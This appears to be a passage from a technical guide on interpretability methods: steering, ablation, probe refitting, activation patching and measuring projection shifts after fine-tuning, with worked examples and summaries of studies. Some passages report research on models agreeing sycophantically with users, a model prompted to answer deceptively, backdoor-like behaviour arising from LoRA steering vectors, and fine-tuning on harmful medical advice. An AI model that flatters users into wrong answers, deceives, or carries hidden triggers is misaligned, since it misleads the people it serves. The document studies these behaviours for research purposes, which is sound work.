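A direction that changes a model's answers might only favour the word "Yes". Researchers can test this by steering along the same direction with different answer formats. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did so in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, using questions about whether a proposed answer was correct. They fitted a mean-difference direction on prompts that asked for "Yes" or "No", and labelled each prompt by whether the proposed answer was correct rather than by the model's reply.

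Jang and colleagues added the direction three quarters of the way through the network and measured the logit of the reply meaning "correct" minus the logit of the reply meaning "incorrect". A push of one standard deviation increased this difference by 2.39 logits when the replies were Yes and No, by 1.30 when A meant correct and B incorrect, and by 0.46 when the letters were swapped. These are averages over 14 combinations of model and dataset. Random directions and directions derived from shuffled labels changed the difference by no more than 0.005.

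The letter formats don't use the word "Yes", so the direction must do more than favour that word. But part of the effect may be a preference for the letter A. If the push adds j towards "correct" and l towards A, the effect is j + l in one format and j − l in the other, which gives:

| Where the push was added | A means correct | B means correct | Judgement part, j | Letter part, l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
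| Half of the network's depth | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Three quarters of its depth | 1.30 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The split is rough, since the two parts may not be additive. It suggests that the direction fitted on Yes/No prompts affects the judgement more cleanly halfway through the network, although its total effect with A as the correct answer is smaller. At 90% of the depth, the effect with B as the correct answer was −0.16, so the push slightly favoured the wrong reply. Even at three quarters of the depth, few verdicts changed. Going from one standard deviation below to one above increased the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points with Yes/No, and by 2.7 with B as the correct answer.

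A probe that reads a judgement near the output has the same problem. At the final layer, the mean-difference probe's AUC fell from 0.815 for the ordinary question to 0.650 for "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" For one model and dataset it fell to 0.174, so the probe ranked most pairs of correct and incorrect answers in the wrong order. Halfway through the network, the AUC was almost the same for both wordings, at 0.786 for the ordinary question and 0.783 for the negated one.

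Jang and colleagues largely fixed this without new labels. They ran the same input with different instructions and subtracted one activation from the other. Since the input stays the same, the difference reflects how the model has to express its judgement. They found the leading directions of these differences, typically about eight, and removed them from the probe's weights, which raised the AUC on the negated question to 0.802. A stance study could do the same with its counterbalanced prompts about keeping or scrapping a tax.

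Stronger regularisation also helped the probe carry over between formats. With a weak penalty, a logistic probe scored 0.79 on Yes/No prompts and 0.62 when B meant correct. With a penalty 10,000 times as strong, it scored 0.84 and 0.81.

### Ablation and refitting the probe

Ablation replaces the activation with

h′ = h − (v·h)v,

where v has length one. Afterwards every passage has a projection of zero, so the probe gives them all the same score. Zero isn't necessarily neutral, though. If opposing passages have a mean projection of 5 and supporting ones a mean of 7, ablation moves both far beyond the opposing side. One can avoid this by setting every projection to the midpoint m:

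h′ = h − (v·h − m)v.

Here m is 6. If the output then changes, the model was sensitive to variation along v.

Random directions are a weak control for ablation. In 4,096 dimensions, each captures on average only about 1/4,096 of the total variance, so removing one does very little. Jiang therefore also removed random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe direction. Ablation is also uninformative when the activations hardly vary along the probe direction, which can happen after converting the weights from standardised features. Removing the direction will then usually do nothing, whether or not the model uses the property. Jiang disregards single-direction ablations when the variance along the probe direction is less than three times that along a random one.

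Many studies treat a large loss of performance after ablation as evidence that the model depends on the property, and a small loss as evidence that it doesn't. Both inferences assume that ablation removed the property, but it may still be readable from the rest of the activation. Suppose a stance y, equal to +1 or −1, appears twice in a two-dimensional activation, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first number. Ablation gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the stance from the second number. The model's answers change if later layers use the first number and stay the same if they use only the second, even though the stance is still in the activation in both cases.

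To check for this, Jiang fitted new probes on the ablated activations of small networks trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones so far, or counting how deeply brackets were nested. After Jiang removed one direction, the new probes' accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. In a transformer trained on brackets, the ablation reduced the model's performance by nearly a third, but the refitted probe still had perfect accuracy.

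A necessity test has to remove the property more completely. In iterative nullspace projection, the researcher fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. The researcher then runs the model with all of these directions removed and compares its performance with runs where a random subspace of the same size is removed. Elazar and colleagues used this kind of erasure in their 2021 experiments.

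Removing the whole set of directions can reverse the conclusion drawn from removing only one. On the odd-or-even task and a related task about permutations, removing one direction reduced the model's performance above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. In the one exception, a run on the odd-or-even task, the refitted probe's accuracy fell to 51.4%, close to the chance level of 50%. The model still performed as well as before, so its performance didn't depend on the linearly readable information at that layer.

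Complete erasure is harder in larger models. Jiang removed up to 256 directions from two pretrained models with 768 dimensions, and refitted probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. A stance study with 4,096 dimensions and 960 training passages would need to judge each refitted probe on held-out topics, because the probe could fit the training labels perfectly even after hundreds of removals. The study should report the probe's remaining AUC next to the change in the model's answers. Even after complete linear erasure, the stance could survive in a non-linear form, and the removed directions may have carried other information that the model needs.

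These problems may explain why Tam's ablations worked unevenly. Without the partisan component, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but still called Medicare for All a step back for patient care. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions or reappear in later layers. Refitting the probe at layer 18 and at later layers would test both ideas.

### Which parts of a direction matter

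A direction can affect a model's output even if the parts most closely aligned with it do very little. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as the sum of a small number of directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature. If feature i has direction d_i and strength f_i in a given activation, the probe's score is approximately

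w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i).

Tiwari and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". A truth probe at layer 20 had an AUC of 0.98. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by their alignment with the probe, |w·d_i|, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in f_i. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

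Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The output was always a valid "True" or "False". The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

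Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction was still relevant to behaviour. The alignment ranking fails partly because it leaves out f_i, so a feature can rank high even if it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6% of the answers. In a breakdown of 90 flips from removing shared features, 86 went from "True" to "False" and overall accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal didn't restore honesty.

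The features with the largest weights in a stance probe may not explain the model's political answers. The weights describe the probe, so measuring each feature's effect on the answers requires a separate intervention on that feature.

### Patching along one direction

Activation patching copies values from a source run into another run of the same model. To test a single direction, a researcher can copy only the component along v:

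h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

Suppose the base passage opposes rent control and has a projection of −1, while the source supports it and has a projection of +1. The patched activation is the base activation with its projection changed to +1. If the model uses v for this stance, its answer should move towards the answer it gives for the source. Because the new projection comes from a real passage, the change can't be larger than the differences between real texts, although the new projection may be unusual in combination with the rest of the base activation. Patching between two passages with the same stance and patching along random directions are useful controls.

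Emneby and colleagues used this method to test their probes for birth years in Llama-2-7B. They took the component for one person, inserted it into a prompt about someone else, and compared the predicted decade of birth with the source person's actual decade. The mean squared error was 13.7 without an intervention, and patching along the unregularised probe direction did not change it. Patching along the ridge direction reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained directly on the results of interventions reduced it to 6.4. The ridge direction was 26° from that direction, and the unregularised direction was 85° from it.

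A probe can have good held-out accuracy even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction. In Llama, poor accuracy on new examples had already cast doubt on the unregularised probe. But in a toy transformer, the unregularised probe's held-out error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, and interventions along its direction still had almost no effect. Most of that probe's weight was on a direction with almost no variance. This direction correlated with the property, but the network didn't use it.

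Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty by its effect under intervention. They picked the best of about a dozen ridge probes this way, so the close agreement with the trained direction comes partly from selection. Researchers who choose the penalty this way in a stance study should measure the effect again on topics they didn't use to make the choice. Even the best directions Emneby and colleagues found left about half of the original error, so none gave full control over the model's answer.

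### Where a user's opinion enters

Patching can also replace a whole activation, one layer at a time, to find the layer at which information reaches a position in the prompt. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* to trace a user's stated opinion. They gave models multiple-choice science questions, first without a user's opinion and then with a user endorsing a wrong answer. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion but wrongly with it.

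At each layer, Chen and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the run without an opinion into the run with one. Let Δ be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer the user endorsed. They measured the recovery as

(Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion).

If Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it, and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. A recovery of 1 means that patching fully restored the preference for the original answer. Patching a very early layer does nothing because the opinion hasn't reached the last token, and attention heads in later layers will still bring it there. At the final layer, the recovery must be 1 because that activation determines the output.

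Both the opinion and the chosen answer differ between these two runs, so comparing them alone can't separate their effects. Chen and colleagues therefore made a third prompt without an opinion, in which they swapped the letters of the correct answer and a wrong one. The model still chose the correct answer, so its chosen letter changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching began to restore the original letter at layer 17 in this control, compared with about layer 12 when the user had given an opinion. The opinion therefore reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved an answer.

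The same division appeared among individual attention heads. Certain heads before layer 17 had an effect mainly when the user stated an opinion. In those runs, probes could decode the answer the user endorsed from these heads' outputs, but they decoded the correct answer poorly. The later heads carried whichever answer the model was going to give. Removing a small set of the early heads eliminated most of the sycophantic agreement and hardly affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the effect was spread over more heads.

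Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same on open-ended trivia questions, so the early heads weren't only tracking a letter. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without naming an answer, different heads suppressed the original answer.

For a political question, a probe at layer 13 could therefore detect the user's stance, while one at layer 20 could detect the answer the model is about to give. This study's questions can't fully separate the two, because Chen and colleagues kept only cases where the model adopted the user's opinion. A stance study should also include prompts where the model disagrees with the user. If the projection follows the user's side there, the direction represents the user's stance, even if steering along it changes the model's answers.

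## Measuring the projection shift after fine-tuning

Researchers measure a projection shift along a direction taken from the original model. If they fitted a new direction to the fine-tuned model, the projections before and after would be measured along different directions, and their difference would be meaningless. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that best tracks the stance, so researchers have to check separately that the original direction still tracks it in the fine-tuned model.

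### Same text, same tokens

The worked design reserves 320 passages on four locked topics for this measurement. For each passage and each layer, the researcher computes

s = u·(h_after − h_before),

where u is the probe direction fitted at that layer of the original model, in raw units. Both activations come from the same token position.

The two models have to receive the same tokens. A fine-tuned model often comes with a new chat template or system prompt, and either would change the activations even if the weights had stayed the same. If each model writes its own reply, s will reflect differences in wording as well as in weights. To measure activations from a reply, researchers can give both models the same prewritten one.

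A quick test of the procedure is to run the original model twice and treat the second run as the fine-tuned model. Every s should be zero. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) got identical vectors from two runs on one chip, but vectors extracted on a newer chip differed by a few parts in a thousand. It's therefore best to run both models on the same hardware and in the same numerical precision.

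### Common shift and separation

Let Δ₊ be the average of s over the supporting passages and Δ₋ the average over the opposing ones. These two numbers give

common shift = (Δ₊ + Δ₋)/2

change in separation = Δ₊ − Δ₋.

Suppose that the original model gives supporting passages a mean projection of +3 and opposing passages a mean of −3. Within each class the projections follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and the probe's cut-off is at zero. Two different fine-tunes, A and B, leave the standard deviation unchanged but move the means:

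| | Original | Fine-tune A | Fine-tune B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of supporting passages | +3 | +7 | +7 |
| Mean of opposing passages | −3 | +1 | −3 |
| Common shift | | 4 | 2 |
| Change in separation | | 0 | +4 |
| d′ | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| Opposing passages scored above zero | 7% | 69% | 7% |

Fine-tune A moves the projections of both classes by 4. The AUC stays at 0.98 because the classes are as separable as before, but the old cut-off now labels 69% of the opposing passages as supporting. Checking only the AUC would therefore miss the shift, and checking only the labels might wrongly suggest that the model had become worse at distinguishing opposing passages from supporting ones.

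Fine-tune B moves the supporting passages by 4 and does not move the opposing ones. The common shift of 2 is the average of 4 and 0. Reporting the shift for each class, Δ₊ and Δ₋, as well shows readers which passages moved.

A change of scale can also change the separation. If fine-tuning made every activation 1.5 times as long, the means would move from ±3 to ±4.5 and the standard deviation would grow from 2 to 3. The separation would rise by 3, but d′ would still be 3 and the classes would overlap as much as before. A report of the change in separation should therefore include the spread after fine-tuning.

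### A constant push

In the simplest case, fine-tuning would add the same vector c to every activation. Δ₊ and Δ₋ would then both equal u·c, giving a common shift and no change in separation, as in fine-tune A.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that generalise in surprising ways after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In many cases, LoRA had essentially added a constant steering vector to the activations, pushing the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly produced the same kind of generalisation, even for backdoors, where the model is supposed to behave differently only when a trigger appears.

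*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) presents evidence of a constant push in 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each original and its fine-tuned version, and averaged the differences between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average difference still revealed what the fine-tuning was about. Adding a multiple of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model produce text that resembled its fine-tuning data. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

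The researchers suspect that the models overfit to something all the training samples share. Removing the constant part made the fine-tuned models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text, which fits this explanation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the bias, although in some cases the model learned less of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

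A common shift can be a real change in the model, because steering also adds a constant vector and can change a model's answers without changing how far apart the two stances are. But if the training data consist of several thousand left-wing answers about housing, the constant vector may reflect housing, the question-and-answer format or a cheerful tone. Any of these could overlap with u, and the projection alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

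### Control fine-tunes

A control fine-tune helps separate the effect of the stance from the general effects of training. The researcher trains a second copy of the original model on data without the slant, using the same method, number of examples and number of steps, and measures its shift on the same passages. If a control trained on unrelated data shifts everything by 3.5, then only about 0.5 of fine-tune A's common shift of 4 is specific to its data. This is an estimate because the subtraction assumes that the general effect of training and the effect of the data add up.

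A control model fine-tuned on unrelated data, such as recipes, accounts only for the shift that any fine-tuning causes. If it never sees a political question, the remaining 0.5 may come from the topic instead of the slant. Fine-tuning the control on balanced political answers in the same format makes it stricter. A copy can also be fine-tuned on the same questions with the opposite slant. If the left-wing version shifts by 4 and the right-wing version by 3 in the same direction, the shift they share is the average, 3.5, and the slant accounts for the 0.5 by which each version differs from it.

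In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) used the stricter kind of control, which they call a placebo. They fine-tuned small models on harmful medical advice, such as playing down serious symptoms, and trained a second copy on correct medical advice with identical settings, so only the quality of the advice differed. The original Qwen2.5-0.5B recommended urgent care in 29% of its answers to 93 prompts describing emergencies. Training on harmful advice lowered this rate by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The placebo caused no significant change, with an interval from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3.

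A study of projection shifts should subtract the shift after training on a control dataset from the shift after training on the target dataset and give an interval for the difference. Testing each shift separately isn't enough. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) compares a base model with versions fine-tuned on eight datasets, using their answers to a political questionnaire instead of their activations. For Gemma on a classification task, the change in social score was not significant after training on a control dataset (p = 0.042, with a threshold of 0.01) but was significant after training on the target dataset (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). These p-values don't measure the size of either change or test whether the two changes differ.

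### Is a shift of 4 large?

The most useful way to judge the size of a shift of 4 is to compare it with the standard deviation within each class in the original model. In the example this is 2, so fine-tune A moved the passages by two standard deviations. This is a large shift, since the average opposing passage ends up where only about one in forty used to be. The standard deviation has to come from the original model, because a fine-tune that widened the classes would otherwise make its own shift look smaller.

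Comparing shifts between layers requires accounting for the length of the activations, which usually grows with depth. Hollowell confirmed this growth in all six versions of Gemma 2 in the study. A shift of 4 is 10% of an activation of length 40 but only 2% of one of length 200. If fine-tuning changed every layer's activations by the same percentage, raw shifts would still grow towards the output, and a plot of them would wrongly suggest that training had mainly affected the late layers.

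Length is a poor substitute for spread, though, because most of an activation's length can come from a component that all prompts share. If the old and new activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.99, they still differ by about 14% of that length. For a length of 100, the difference is 14, which would be seven standard deviations in the example if it pointed along u.

Random directions show how much of the shift any direction would pick up. Suppose the average activation moves by a total distance D in a space with d dimensions. The squares of its projections onto d perpendicular directions add up to D², so the average square is D²/d. If all directions are equally likely, a random one will therefore pick up a shift of typical size

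D/√d.

With D = 32 and d = 4,096, D/√d is 32/64 = 0.5, so fine-tune A's shift of 4 along the stance direction is eight times the typical shift along a random direction.

Random directions are an easy comparison to beat here too, even by a factor of eight, because both the probe direction and the effect of fine-tuning may lean towards the directions in which activations vary most. A fairer comparison uses directions built from unrelated labels, with the same passages, layer and estimator. The worked design already provides two such labels, tone and negation. Shuffling the stance labels and refitting gives as many more directions as needed. Each shift should be divided by the spread along its own direction, and for shuffled labels only the size of the shift counts, since its sign is arbitrary. If fine-tune A moves the passages by 2 standard deviations along the stance direction and by 2.5 along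 the tone direction, it would be premature to call this a political shift.

Finally, the same fine-tune gives different results when repeated with a new random seed, which changes the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added matrices. Suppose five runs of fine-tune A give common shifts of 4.0, 2.5, 5.5, 3.2 and 4.8. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 1.2. If five runs of the control have a mean of 3.5 and the same standard deviation, the difference of 0.5 has a standard error of

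1.2 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.76.

The effect that seemed specific to the data could easily be chance. With only one run of each, the researcher could have estimated the uncertainty only from variation across the passages. If the difference between the two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 1 across the 320 passages, the standard error would appear to be 0.056, and 0.5 would look like an overwhelming effect. That calculation shows that these two particular models differ on passages like these, but not whether the slant of the data caused the difference.

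### Emotion readings before and after training

Hollowell applied probes for emotions, rather than stances, to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning. The probe for each of 171 emotions, such as "playful" or "remorseful", was the mean activation over stories depicting that emotion minus the mean over all stories. At each size, Hollowell took the probes from the tuned model and applied the same probes to both versions.

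The prompts were 500 emotionally neutral dialogues. A reading was the cosine between a probe and a dialogue's activation, averaged over its tokens from the fiftieth onward, about two thirds of the way through the network. Averaging over the dialogues gave each model a profile of 171 numbers, one per emotion. These are the correlations between the profiles before and after tuning:

| Gemma 2 | Raw readings | After centring |
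|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.997 | 0.833 |
| 9 billion parameters | 0.999 | −0.121 |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.999 | 0.954 |

The raw profiles agree almost perfectly because all the activations point in nearly the same direction. If we scale each dialogue's activation to length one and average them, the average has a length of about 0.94. This shared component largely determines the readings in both versions, so the correlation would be high even if fine-tuning had changed much else.

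Centring means subtracting each model's own average activation before taking the cosines. It reduces the length of the average vector from about 0.94 to about 0.02. After centring, agreement remained substantial in the smallest and largest models but disappeared in the 9-billion-parameter model, where a few dimensions with very high variance caused the disagreement. Leaving out the most variable dimension raised the correlation to 0.77, and leaving out 21 dimensions raised it to 0.96.

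The value of −0.121 is weak evidence that tuning rearranged the emotional readings. If the readings had been plain projections, centring would have made every average zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. A cosine divides each deviation by its length before averaging, which leaves a small remainder. The centred profiles consist of this remainder, which can be reproducible without measuring how much any emotion has shifted.

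The same arithmetic applies to stance. With equal numbers of supporting and opposing passages, subtracting each model's own mean removes the shift common to both groups and leaves only the change in separation, so fine-tune A would appear to have done nothing. Subtracting the original model's mean from both versions preserves the shift. Standardising each model with its own means and standard deviations also removes the shift, and it's easy to do by accident.

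An emotion's shift is its raw reading after tuning minus its reading before. The shifts agreed much less than the profiles did. Across the 171 emotions, the shifts in the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters correlated at 0.54, but the largest model's shifts correlated at only 0.23 and 0.17 with those of the smaller two. Two profiles can therefore agree at 0.999 even when the difference between them follows no pattern that holds across model sizes.

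In the largest model, tuning most lowered the readings for emotions related to guilt and wistfulness, including "regretful", "remorseful" and "nostalgic". It raised the readings for "resigned", "docile" and several forms of anxiety. Hollowell then predicted that the readings for five of the lowered emotions would also fall on twelve new scenarios. All five did, but the combined test of the three main ones gave p = 0.056, and Hollowell counted the prediction as unconfirmed. Those three ranked 35th, 56th and 58th among all the emotions by size of drop.

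### The shifts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Hollowell modelled this comparison on published results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That analysis also took its emotion vectors from stories and used the same set for the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. It recorded activations at a single token, the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. The prompts included neutral questions and emotionally difficult ones, such as a lonely user who wants the model to replace family and friends.

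Post-training raised the reading for "brooding" most, from an average cosine of −0.014 to 0.027, followed by "gloomy" and "reflective". It lowered the reading for "spiteful" most, and also lowered those for "playful" and "exuberant". The readings moved in much the same way on neutral and difficult prompts (the shifts correlated at 0.90), so most of the change looks like a common shift.

Gemma's shifts hardly resemble Claude's. Across the emotions, the correlation between them was −0.24, 0.23 and 0.03 for the three Gemma sizes, from smallest to largest. In the smallest model, tuning raised "spiteful" by 0.023, the fourth-largest rise. "Reflective", which rose so much in Claude, was among the ten emotions that fell most in the largest Gemma model. The studies differ in their models, prompts and token positions, so this isn't a failed replication. An activation just before a reply can reflect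 the tone of the coming answer, while an average over a neutral dialogue mostly reflects the text the model is reading. A stance study could report the shift at both the last word of a passage and the start of the model's reply, since the two should differ in the same way.

### Which prompts to use

Measuring the shift only on political passages leaves it unclear whether fine-tuning changed how the model handles politics or how it handles everything, so it helps to run neutral prompts through both models too. If activations for recipes and arithmetic problems move as far along u as those for arguments about rent control, the shift is probably about the same for any input. If only the activations for political passages move, the shift depends on the content.

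The best measurements of this difference come from models trained to play a word game. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared four original models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families with 20 fine-tuned versions of each. Each version had learned to hide a particular secret word. They recorded activations at four positions in each of 20 prompts, ten neutral and ten from the game.

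To measure movement, they scale the activations from before and after fine-tuning to the same length, then divide the squared distance between them by the original model's variance over neutral prompts. A value of 1 means fine-tuning moved an activation about as far as activations on neutral prompts typically lie from their average. The measure includes movement in every direction, so it gives an upper limit on the shift along any one direction but doesn't measure that shift.

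| Model | Prompts from the game | Neutral prompts | Ratio | Ratio of plain distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | 0.088 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | 0.097 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | 0.101 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | 0.177 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

Blasi Núñez and colleagues conclude that activations moved roughly 3 to 5 times as much on prompts from the training domain. That is correct for squared distances, but a projection shift is an unsquared distance. The last column, which takes the square root of each ratio, is therefore the better guide to the projection shifts one might see. Movement on neutral prompts was also far from zero. Its square root is between 0.30 and 0.42, about a third of the typical spread.

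The chat template offers another way to isolate a constant push. Activations at the template tokens before the user's message are the same for every message, so any difference between the two models there can't depend on the prompt. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used a second network to translate activation differences into words, and found that these positions were often the best places to recover the secret word. The projection shift there is a single number that takes almost no compute, but the push at the end of a passage may be different.

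Not every study finds a shift on unrelated prompts. *Personality Vector* (2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with versions fine-tuned to show particular personality traits, using the cosine between the two models' activations at each layer. It reports no significant difference on mathematics problems, so the fine-tuning may not have affected unrelated prompts. But a raw cosine is an insensitive measure when most of each activation is a component that all prompts share, so it might not detect a constant shift of the size found in the word-game models. Projecting the same activations onto a personality direction, in units of the original spread, would be a more sensitive test.

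Three sets of prompts make sense for the worked design: the locked political passages, prompts in the style of the fine-tuning data, and neutral texts of similar length. None of the sets should include the fine-tuning data itself, because a model can respond differently to sentences it has memorised.

### Where in the network the shift appears

A plot of the shift at each layer can be misread in the same way as a plot of probe accuracy at each layer. The residual stream carries earlier changes forward, so a shift measured at layer 25 may have originated at layer 8. Each layer also has its own probe direction, so a jump between neighbouring layers can come from the difference between their directions as well as from the effect of fine-tuning there.

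Ciaperoni and colleagues ran 150 medical prompts through Qwen2.5-0.5B before and after training it on harmful advice, and compared the activations using linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). CKA measures how far prompts that are similar to each other in one model are also similar in the other. It equals 1 if the two sets of activations are identical apart from a rotation, a constant shift or a change of scale. The early layers hardly differed between the two models, and the difference was concentrated in the last three layers, most of all the third from last.

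The layer-by-layer profiles correlated at 0.99 when Ciaperoni and colleagues paraphrased the prompts, and again across three training seeds. A few layers that stand out every time can produce such a high correlation, so it is better evidence of where the models diverge than of the finer shape of the curve. It also doesn't show that training moved the activations in the same direction with each seed.

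A fine-tune can produce a large projection shift without changing CKA. CKA subtracts each model's mean activation, so a constant shift, which adds the same vector to every activation, leaves it at exactly 1 however large the shift is. The shift in fine-tune A could have begun at layer 5 without showing up in a CKA profile. The late-layer divergence in the medical models must therefore come from something other than a constant shift, and their CKA profile can't show whether there was a constant shift in earlier layers.

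To test whether the late layers mattered, Ciaperoni and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activation at the third-to-last layer with the original model's at every step of the reply. The rate of urgent-care recommendations rose by 11.8 percentage points, while the same replacement at the third layer had no significant effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the change arose in the late layers. A replacement so close to the output should move the answers back towards the original wherever the change arose, while after a replacement at the third layer, nearly all the fine-tuned layers still run. Repeating the replacement at each layer in turn, and applying the same CKA comparison to the placebo model, would show more about where the harmful training acted.

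A difference in the late layers can also originate in the base model. Hollowell compared the pattern of similarities among the 171 emotion vectors before and after fine-tuning, and found that the difference grew from the early to the late third of the network at every model size. In the largest model, the increase came entirely from the last two layers. Without them, the average difference in the late third fell from 0.0213 to 0.0043, less than in the early third. The base model was unusual here because the pattern in its last layer differed from that in its other late layers, a difference that barely appeared in the tuned model.

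The average shift in the emotion readings showed no steady trend with depth. It rose and then fell in the smallest Gemma model and did the opposite in the other two, whereas Claude's shifts reportedly grew towards the middle and late layers. There is no standard depth at which to look for the effect of fine-tuning, so the layer for the main measurement should be chosen using the original model's results on the selection topics, before anyone has seen the shifts.

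## Checking that the old probe still reads the fine-tuned model

Suppose that supporting and opposing passages are 6 apart along the probe direction in the original model and only 3 apart after fine-tuning. This could mean that the two stances have moved closer together. The projections would look the same if the stances were as far apart as before but the line between them had rotated by 60°, because the old direction would then capture only half the distance.

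Three measurements can be used to distinguish a rotated line from stances that have moved closer together: the AUC of the transferred probe on the fine-tuned model, the AUC of a probe retrained on that model, and the angle between the two models' class-mean differences. The transferred probe keeps its old weights, offset and standardisation. The retrained probe uses the same passages, layer and estimator, but is fitted to the new activations. If each class has a standard deviation of 2 in every direction, the transferred probe's AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.86 in both cases. A retrained probe would still reach 0.98 if the line had rotated, but only 0.86 if the stances had moved closer together.

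In the worked design, both probes are trained on the same 20 topics and tested on the same four locked ones. Four topics give only a rough comparison, so it's worth repeating the five rotations on the fine-tuned model's activations too, which gives a pair of AUCs for each of the 20 topics.

### One coordinate system for the angle

An angle between two mean differences makes sense only if both are in the same units. In the earlier example, the classes differ by (2, 1) and the coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the difference unchanged but doubles the first standard deviation to 4. If we standardise each model by its own standard deviations, the differences become (1, 2) and (0.5, 2), which are 13° apart even though the original difference has not rotated.

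Tsatsos avoids this by dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. Using each model's own standard deviations instead changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers he used.

The angle between two probes' weights is a worse measure of rotation than the angle between mean differences. For the same pairs of models, the cosine was 0.82 to 0.86 between mean differences but 0.67 to 0.77 between probe weights. Regularised probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree, so Tsatsos treats the cosines between weights as lower bounds on agreement.

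### What a rotation costs

Suppose that in the fine-tuned model the two classes are equal round Gaussian clouds, meaning that each is normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. Let δ be the difference between their means and D its length. A probe along δ has the means D apart, so

d′ (own direction) = D/σ.

The transferred probe points along u, at an angle θ to δ. Along u, the means are u·δ = D cos θ apart. The spread is still σ, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. Therefore

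d′ (old direction) = D cos θ/σ,

and the share of d′ that the old probe keeps is cos θ.

After a 30° rotation, the old probe still measures 0.87 of the separation. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a d′ of √2·Φ⁻¹(0.93) ≈ 2.09, and 87% of that is 1.81, which gives an AUC of about 0.90. Even at 60° the AUC would be 0.77. A moderate rotation therefore lowers a classifier's AUC only slightly, but it matters more for a projection shift. If the stances stay 6 apart and the line between them rotates by 30°, the measured separation drops to 5.2, and a careless reader would conclude that fine-tuning had brought them closer together.

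The share of d′ that the old probe keeps is measured against the best direction in the new model, which may separate the classes better than any direction in the original did. Suppose fine-tuning keeps the old difference and adds a new one at right angles, so that δ goes from (2, 0) to (2, 1.15), a rotation of 30°. The old probe's d′ is now 87% of the best available. But the means are still 2 apart along the old direction, so the old probe works as well as before.

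Real classes vary more in some directions than in others, and then cos θ can be wrong even as a share. Suppose δ goes from (1, 0, 2) to (0, 1, 2), a rotation of 37°. If passages with the same stance vary much more in the first two coordinates than in the third, a good probe will rely almost entirely on the third, which hasn't changed. The probe then keeps a share close to 1, although the formula predicts 0.80.

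### Eight successors of four base models

Tsatsos ran the three comparisons on probes for unsafe requests. He trained them on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as "kill" for both a Python process and a person. Each base model had two successors, the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1.

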